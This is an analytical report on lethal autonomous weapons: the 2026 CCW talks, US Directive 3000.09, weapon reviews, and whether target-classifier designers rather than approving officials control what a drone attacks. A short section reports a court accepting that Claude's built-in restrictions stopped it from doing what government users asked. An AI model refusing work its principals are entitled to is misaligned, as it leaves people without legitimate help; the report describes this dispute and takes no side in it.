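The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on September 4, after the text had changed again in the final week. Greece told the group that it preferred the original wording of paragraph 36 but could accept "control and human judgment," according to a United Nations transcript. A week later, Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.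 The chair told the same meeting, without listing the measures, that the report specified how states should exercise control and human judgment. Paragraph 36 may therefore no longer name types of targets.

The group's report doesn't bind anyone. The group's task was to formulate elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. Turkey stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

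The Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the group works, came next and ended in Geneva on November 21. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. A news report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) states that the United States was among the opponents of a negotiating mandate and that nearly 100 countries supported one.

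The Swiss foreign ministry described the same outcome as a mandate to start drafting an instrument, while campaigners called it watered down. Both descriptions are defensible, because governments can now draft a text but have not agreed that it will be binding. Until they do, limits on target types come from the general law of war and each country's own policy.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

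The best-known national policy is US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version appears to be current, as Sari still cited it in August 2026. The directive doesn't restrict autonomous weapons to particular types of target. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ..." and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

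The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operators' intentions, and within other relevant operational limits. If it can't, it must break off or get operator input before continuing. A drone can apply this rule to time and area fairly easily, but if it is limited to armored vehicles and mislabels a tractor as one, the rule won't cause it to break off.

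The directive addresses this by requiring the armed forces to test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. Tests of the example drone should include camouflage, decoys and the vehicles it is likely to encounter on farms. The directive sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials, so two programs could both comply while having very different evidence about false positives.

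Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

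A drone that searches for armored vehicles without supervision would need this approval. The officials would approve it for the target sets and environments its developers intend, without knowing the specific area where a commander would use it or how much civilian traffic is there. A weapon can therefore pass the senior review on good evidence and still be unsuitable for a particular mission.

### Reviews of new and modified weapons

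Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review every new weapon they develop or acquire and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States also reviews its weapons under its own regulations. Before the UN group adopted its report, Turkey said that each state should conduct such reviews in line with its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

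The words "some or all circumstances" matter for a weapon with a target-class limit because the example drone, with the same classifier and authorization, may be lawful over a desert with a column of tanks and unlawful over a busy farming district. A reviewer who only marked it "lawful" would leave out most of what the commander needs. A more useful approval would name the permitted target classes and surroundings and state the error rates on which it rests.

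Software updates make reviews harder. The December 2025 draft asked states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It also asked them to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during use, without human intervention. The US directive requires new tests after changes to a weapon, and a new senior review if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially.

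None of these rules gives a number for "significant" or "substantial." The update described earlier slightly raised the classifier's accuracy in a balanced test but doubled the number of false positives in the commander's area. A reviewer who compared only the accuracy figures could reasonably treat the update as minor. Reviewers would do better to look at the change in false positives and estimate how many other vehicles the drone is likely to meet.

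The definition that the UN group adopted in September may also widen what states must review. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target. Sari points out that this could include parts of a network that are not weapons themselves (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A scout drone that sends its labels to an attack drone might then need a legal review even though it carries no warhead. Sari finds it unclear whether governments intended this.

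## Whether control passes from approving officials to classifier designers

The law requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to verify its targets. For the example drone, these officials choose the term "armored vehicles", but the classifier's designers decide most of what it covers. If the designers' choices determine whether the drone hits a police truck, the officials may no longer control the attack.

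### The choices behind a label

Experts differ on who defines a target profile. Sari describes weapons that match sensor data against a profile their operators defined in advance, while Moyes says that developers define it. Both can be right about the same weapon. An operator may pick "armored vehicle" from a menu, but someone else made the menu and trained the software that identifies the targets.

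Armed forces publish little about how they divide this work, so the table gives a likely division rather than a documented one.

| Choice | Who probably decides | What the approving official probably sees |
|---|---|---|
| Label list | Engineers, working from the armed force's written requirement | The names of the labels |
| Hard cases, such as armored ambulances | Whoever writes the instructions for labeling pictures, or the labelers themselves | Nothing, unless someone lists the exceptions |
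| Training examples | The data team, limited by the pictures it can get | At most a summary |
| Objects used as negatives | The data team | Nothing |
| Threshold | Engineers, to meet a required detection or false-alarm rate | Perhaps a setting such as "strict", without the error rates behind it |
| Updates | The company or a military software office | A version number |

An official who authorizes targets by class can permit or forbid only classes that have a label. If one label covers all armored vehicles, the official can't spare armored ambulances by choosing labels. A separate label for ambulances lets the official leave them off the permitted list, but the classifier then has to tell an ambulance from a troop carrier that may have the same hull.

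Hard cases include ambulances, recovery vehicles, which tow broken-down tanks and often have a tank's hull without its gun, and the armored trucks that some police forces drive. An official would probably accept an attack on the recovery vehicle but not on the others, because the law protects ambulances and police officers are generally civilians. Labeling instructions to "mark any vehicle with armor plate as armored" would put all of them in the target class. An ambulance's painted red cross also may not show up in an infrared image.

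The training examples narrow or widen the class further. If nine in ten pictures of armored vehicles show Soviet-designed tanks from above, the classifier may miss a Western troop carrier seen from the side. Training pictures of things outside the class, called negatives, matter just as much. A classifier trained with only cars and vans as negatives may not learn to tell a tank from a harvester.

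The threshold then sets how close the resemblance must be. In the running example, a stricter threshold cut wrong matches from 20 to two. A later update can change all of these choices at once.

### The case that control moves to the designers

Suppose a commander signs an authorization on Monday for a drone to attack tanks. On Tuesday, an engineer lowers the classifier's threshold so that the drone will find more camouflaged tanks. The drone may now hit a tractor that it would have ignored on Monday, although the authorization has not changed. Tying the authorization to a tested version of the classifier would stop such a change from taking effect unnoticed, but it would not give the commander any say in that version's threshold.

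The Patriot shootdown of 2003 fits this account fairly well. The crew followed its procedures, and whoever programmed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles had in effect decided before the war that an aircraft descending as the Tornado did would count as a missile. FlightGlobal quoted a senior Royal Air Force source as saying that Patriot's targeting was so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet its criteria.

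The Ministry of Defence published five of the British board's 12 recommendations, and none of the five was to narrow the criteria. The closest was for British liaison officers at US Central Command to follow up on what the Americans did. The board could criticize the criteria but not change them, because the system belonged to the US Army.

Still, influencing an attack is different from controlling it. The engineer who lowers the threshold doesn't know where the drone will fly, can't send it anywhere and can't call it off. The armed force also writes the requirement, tests the product and can refuse to buy it. An official who signs without asking about the threshold leaves the engineer's choice in place, but could have prevented that by asking.

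### The case that officials and designers share control

The number of civilian vehicles at risk depends on both groups. If f is the share of unarmored vehicles that the classifier mislabels and N is the number of unarmored vehicles in the area, then on average:

wrong matches = f × N

The designers largely determine f, the share of other vehicles that the classifier wrongly matches. The official largely determines N, the number of other vehicles present, by choosing the area and the hour. In the running example, either group could cut the wrong matches from 20 to two. The designers could lower f from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, or the official could choose an area with 200 other vehicles instead of 2,000.

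However, the official needs to know the error rate f to choose the area well. An official who will accept two wrong matches can send the drone over 2,000 vehicles outside the target class if f is 0.1 percent, but over only 200 if f is 1 percent. The designers can set f without knowing anything about the area, and they set it for every mission at once. Officials therefore have a meaningful share of control only if somebody tells them f.

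Officials have always depended on engineers, and on other people's judgment of what a target looks like. A commander who orders a tank company to attack armored vehicles hasn't defined the class either, and the gunners learned to recognize it in a course somebody else designed. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses a similar case in civil aviation. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to an automatic system that steers them away from other aircraft. They can't check all of its engineering, so they rely on designers, inspectors and mechanics.

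On this view, a pilot still has a duty to find out beforehand, or have others find out, whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. The designers have a duty not to make this impossible or unduly difficult. By the same standard, a commander should ask for the drone's false-positive rate, and a company that keeps it secret has failed in its duty.

Governments disagree about whether the law lets several people share responsibility for such a weapon. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that engineers and technicians help determine an autonomous weapon's effects during its development. On one reading of the law, a single person must still answer for the decision to use the weapon, normally the commander, who is best placed to judge the circumstances. On another, several people in the chain of command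 can share responsibility.

Critics of the second reading say it leaves nobody fully responsible because everyone shares the responsibility. Its supporters reply that armed forces already make decisions in layers. They see no problem as long as it is clear who decides what, and people can foresee the weapon's effects, manage them and trace each decision afterward.

That reply works for a planned air strike, where a file can record who checked the intelligence and who approved the target. For the drone, it would require a record of who decided that ambulances count as armored vehicles, and that record may not exist. An engineer at a private company is also outside the chain of command, so even under the second reading, it isn't clear that the engineer shares responsibility.

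The Patriot case is best described as shared control. The board listed eight contributory factors, and the classification criteria were only one of them. Commanders and planners controlled most of the others, such as the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the flight routes. McCarthy's finding that the units in Kuwait could have narrowed the criteria themselves also supports this description.

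### The case that nobody is in control

A trained classifier may also apply a boundary that neither the official nor the designers chose. Suppose a very simple classifier uses only a vehicle's width. Every tank in its training pictures is at least 3.3 meters wide, and every other vehicle is at most 2.5 meters wide. Any dividing line between those widths sorts all the pictures correctly. If the training procedure puts the line halfway, at 2.9 meters, a harvester 3 meters wide counts as a tank. A line at 3.1 meters would have fitted the pictures equally well and excluded the harvester, but nobody considered which line to use.

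A modern image classifier has millions of adjustable numbers instead of one, so its training pictures are consistent with many more possible boundaries. In a book chapter on machine learning and the law of armed conflict, the legal scholar Joshua Hughes argues that people find it nearly impossible to understand how such software decides, and that it can appear to work as intended when it doesn't. This makes it harder for operators, commanders and weapons reviewers to meet their legal duties. Hughes accepts that some very narrow uses could be lawful, but opposes this kind of target recognition in fully autonomous weapons unless the software can explain itself and take account of context.

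Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. They also repeat a story, probably a legend, about software that sorted enemy from friendly tanks by the clouds in the pictures. The wolf example is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers had deliberately picked pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They controlled the boundary between wolves and huskies by choosing the pictures, even though they couldn't write it down.

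The designers of the width classifier could do the same. If they added a few 3-meter harvesters to the negatives, every line that fitted the pictures would lie between 3 and 3.3 meters. They could also test the finished classifier on harvesters and refuse to release it if it failed. They can't control in this way how it responds to objects that nobody thought to include in the training or the tests. They can reduce the number of such objects, but they can never know that none remain.

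The British organization Article 36 proposes a legal ban on weapons that could change the conditions under which they apply force, and on weapons whose conditions people can't effectively understand. Whether the second part would cover the drone depends on what counts as understanding. Almost any modern image classifier would fail if people had to be able to state the rule it follows, but some would pass if good test results on several thousand varied vehicles were enough. The stricter interpretation seems too demanding, since nobody can state the exact rule by which a human gunner recognizes a tank. But a gunner knows what a harvester is for, and anyone can ask the gunner about an unusual vehicle beforehand.

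Patriot is a poor example of lost control because people had programmed its criteria, and the British board could find out what they were based on and conclude that they were too broad. If a trained classifier had labeled the Tornado a missile, investigators could have replayed the recording and looked for other aircraft that produced the same mistake, but they might not have found any rule to call too broad.

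### Tracking and tracing

Many governments have called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without defining it exactly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive a definition from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The first condition fails when someone with a severe phobia of open spaces sees good reason to run into the street and help a stranger but cannot do it. The second can fail under brainwashing, because the reasons a person responds to may be someone else's.

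The first part of the theory sets a condition called tracking, under which a weapon has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. To make this precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. The drone should label a vehicle as a target if it is one the official means to attack. If the vehicle were anything else, in a wide range of surroundings, the drone should not label it as a target. The classifier needn't be perfect, but somebody has to set a reasonable standard of reliability.

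Suppose the official who approved the mission learns that a hospital is moving patients in armored ambulances, and wants to spare them. If the drone's classifier has one label for all armored vehicles, the official can cancel the mission or move it elsewhere, but can't make the drone attack the tanks and spare the ambulances. The official's reasons about place and time can affect what the drone attacks, but a reason for sparing one kind of armored vehicle can't.

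An official who knows only the class name may be lucky enough to have designers who thought to exclude ambulances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept this, because their condition doesn't require a weapon to track the operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people in the chain, such as designers or lawmakers. A weapon can therefore be under meaningful human control without being under the control of the official who authorized it. A treaty that required only meaningful human control in this sense would not prevent control from passing to designers.

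The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand its capabilities and possible effects, or be in a position to. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for what the weapon does. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to act responsibly at the moment of a crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

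An official who knows only the class name probably expects to be held to account, but doesn't know what the drone will attack. Whether that official meets the condition depends on what "in a position to understand" requires. An official who never asks for a test report that contains the error rates resembles the driver who chose to drink. If the company won't release the rates, or nobody has measured them, the official is not in a position to understand and fails the condition.

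The designers may fail this condition for the opposite reason. An engineer might know that the classifier mislabels one harvester in ten, but assume that no commander would fly the drone over farmland in August. The commander might accept responsibility for every strike, but assume that a weapon that passed its tests can recognize a harvester. The condition requires one person to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, and here neither does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this situation in general terms and call it a responsibility gap.

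Roorda argues that existing NATO targeting procedures are enough, because commanders who follow them will use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and those who don't are clearly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control a weapon from a distance and well in advance, but doubt that commanders will understand the weapon just because a procedure requires them to. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists six matters a general would have to consider first, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. Commanders may also feel less responsible for decisions they base on a computer's output.

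An attack can meet both conditions and still be unacceptable. On this account, an official who signs after reading that about half of the drone's matches will be wrong is in meaningful control of the weapon. That official would also be to blame for the strikes on civilian vehicles.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), who work on military robots, argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that control is the wrong thing to ask for because the idea assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer to build on mission command, which NATO and many Western armed forces have adopted. Under this approach, leaders state their intent, the outcome they want and the risk they will accept, then trust subordinates to work out how to proceed.

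Having a commander set the acceptable risk is attractive for target-class limits because it keeps engineers from making that decision. The commander could specify that no more than one match in 20 may be wrong. The engineers would then have to find a classifier threshold that achieves this in the area, or report that none does.

A classifier, however, is not much like a subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues draw on Australian doctrine, in which trust depends on competence at the assigned task and commanders must ensure that everyone understands the problem. A gunner ordered to attack armored vehicles to stop the enemy from crossing a river can work out that hitting an armored ambulance would not serve that purpose. The drone's classifier has no access to the purpose and applies only the label.

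Hepworth and colleagues recognize that machines fit mission command imperfectly, and rate several of its principles as both "yes" and "no" for machines. If a commander states an intent and leaves the rest to the drone, the designers' choices about labels and thresholds will replace a human subordinate's judgment. Meaningful human command could leave designers with more influence than they have now, unless the commander's limit on risk comes with a measured error rate.

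### What developers answer for

The law is much less clear about designers than about commanders. According to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), another SIPRI report, people who develop or use such a weapon could be guilty of a war crime if they intend it to attack protected people or objects. They could also be guilty if they know it will cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

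An engineer who lowers a threshold to find more tanks does not intend such an attack, and may not know enough about any mission to foresee excessive harm. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Bo and colleagues also find it unclear when a developer's act or omission amounts to taking part in one. A careless choice of negative examples is therefore unlikely to lead to a conviction, even if people die as a result.

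A state's responsibility is broader because it can cover any violation by people whose conduct the law attributes to that state. This may give victims' governments someone to complain to, but it doesn't identify which decision went wrong. Digital logs could help investigators find that decision, although Bo and colleagues caution that how autonomous weapons affect such investigations in practice is not well understood.

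They recommend that governments spell out what knowledge and care they expect from each person who develops or uses an autonomous weapon, and how decisions at different stages should fit together. For a target-class limit, such a standard could require designers to report the error rate for each kind of vehicle they tested and name the common kinds they didn't test, and require officials to read this report before signing. If the designers had reported that they never tested harvesters, an official who sent the drone over farmland at harvest time would bear most of the blame for hitting one, but if the designers had concealed the omission, they would bear most of it.

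### When a government distrusts its supplier

*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned a supplier's influence over language models rather than onboard classifiers. The D.C. Circuit upheld a decision to exclude Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, from the department's supply chain. Anthropic had refused to relax contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance.

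Two of the three judges accepted that Claude posed a security risk, partly because restrictions Anthropic builds into its models had stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. The third judge dissented. In August, a federal judge in California had ruled that a related designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

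The dispute was about restrictions that a supplier had imposed openly and deliberately. The designers of a target classifier may want to do exactly what the armed force asks and still accidentally build one that counts police trucks as armored vehicles. Changing suppliers would not solve that problem, because the next company would also have to choose labels, pictures and a threshold. Bringing the work inside the armed forces would not help much either if the approving official still saw only the class name.

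### Approving more than a class name

Officials could regain much of the decision if they approved error rates and thresholds along with the class. The commander in the running example could then choose between two tested settings rather than approve only "armored vehicles". One setting would be expected to make 18 correct matches and 20 wrong ones in the area, and the other 14 correct and two wrong. Even without understanding the classifier's scores, the commander could see that the stricter setting would be expected to make four fewer correct matches and 18 fewer wrong ones. Someone would still have to estimate the traffic in the area and check that the test conditions resemble the mission.

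A commander who has this choice may pick the looser setting when under attack, to stop more tanks. Senior officials could set a minimum standard in advance that commanders may tighten but not relax. They should also avoid an automatic default. In 2003, nobody had to approve the broad Patriot criteria for use in Kuwait, because they applied unless somebody changed them. If a drone couldn't take off until a named person had chosen a setting, someone would at least have to consider it.

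Officials can't tell from numbers alone which vehicles the classifier gets wrong, so they should also see pictures of what it matches. The most useful set would be a random sample of matches from an unarmed flight over the area or a similar one. In 20 random matches at the looser setting, an official would expect to see ten or eleven vehicles that weren't armored. At the stricter setting, where 88 percent of matches are correct, there is about an 8 percent chance that 20 pictures would include no mistakes. Officials can therefore use a small sample to spot a bad classifier quickly, but not to establish that a classifier is good.

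A random sample will also usually miss rare vehicles. Designers should add pictures of hard cases, such as ambulances, recovery vehicles and police trucks, each with the classifier's label. They should include some of the unarmored vehicles with the highest scores, because a stricter threshold is least likely to remove those mistakes.

An official who finds that the classifier matches a police truck to the target class can't retrain the classifier the same day, but can choose the stricter setting if it excludes the truck, keep the drone away from the town, or withhold approval until the designers have retrained the classifier.
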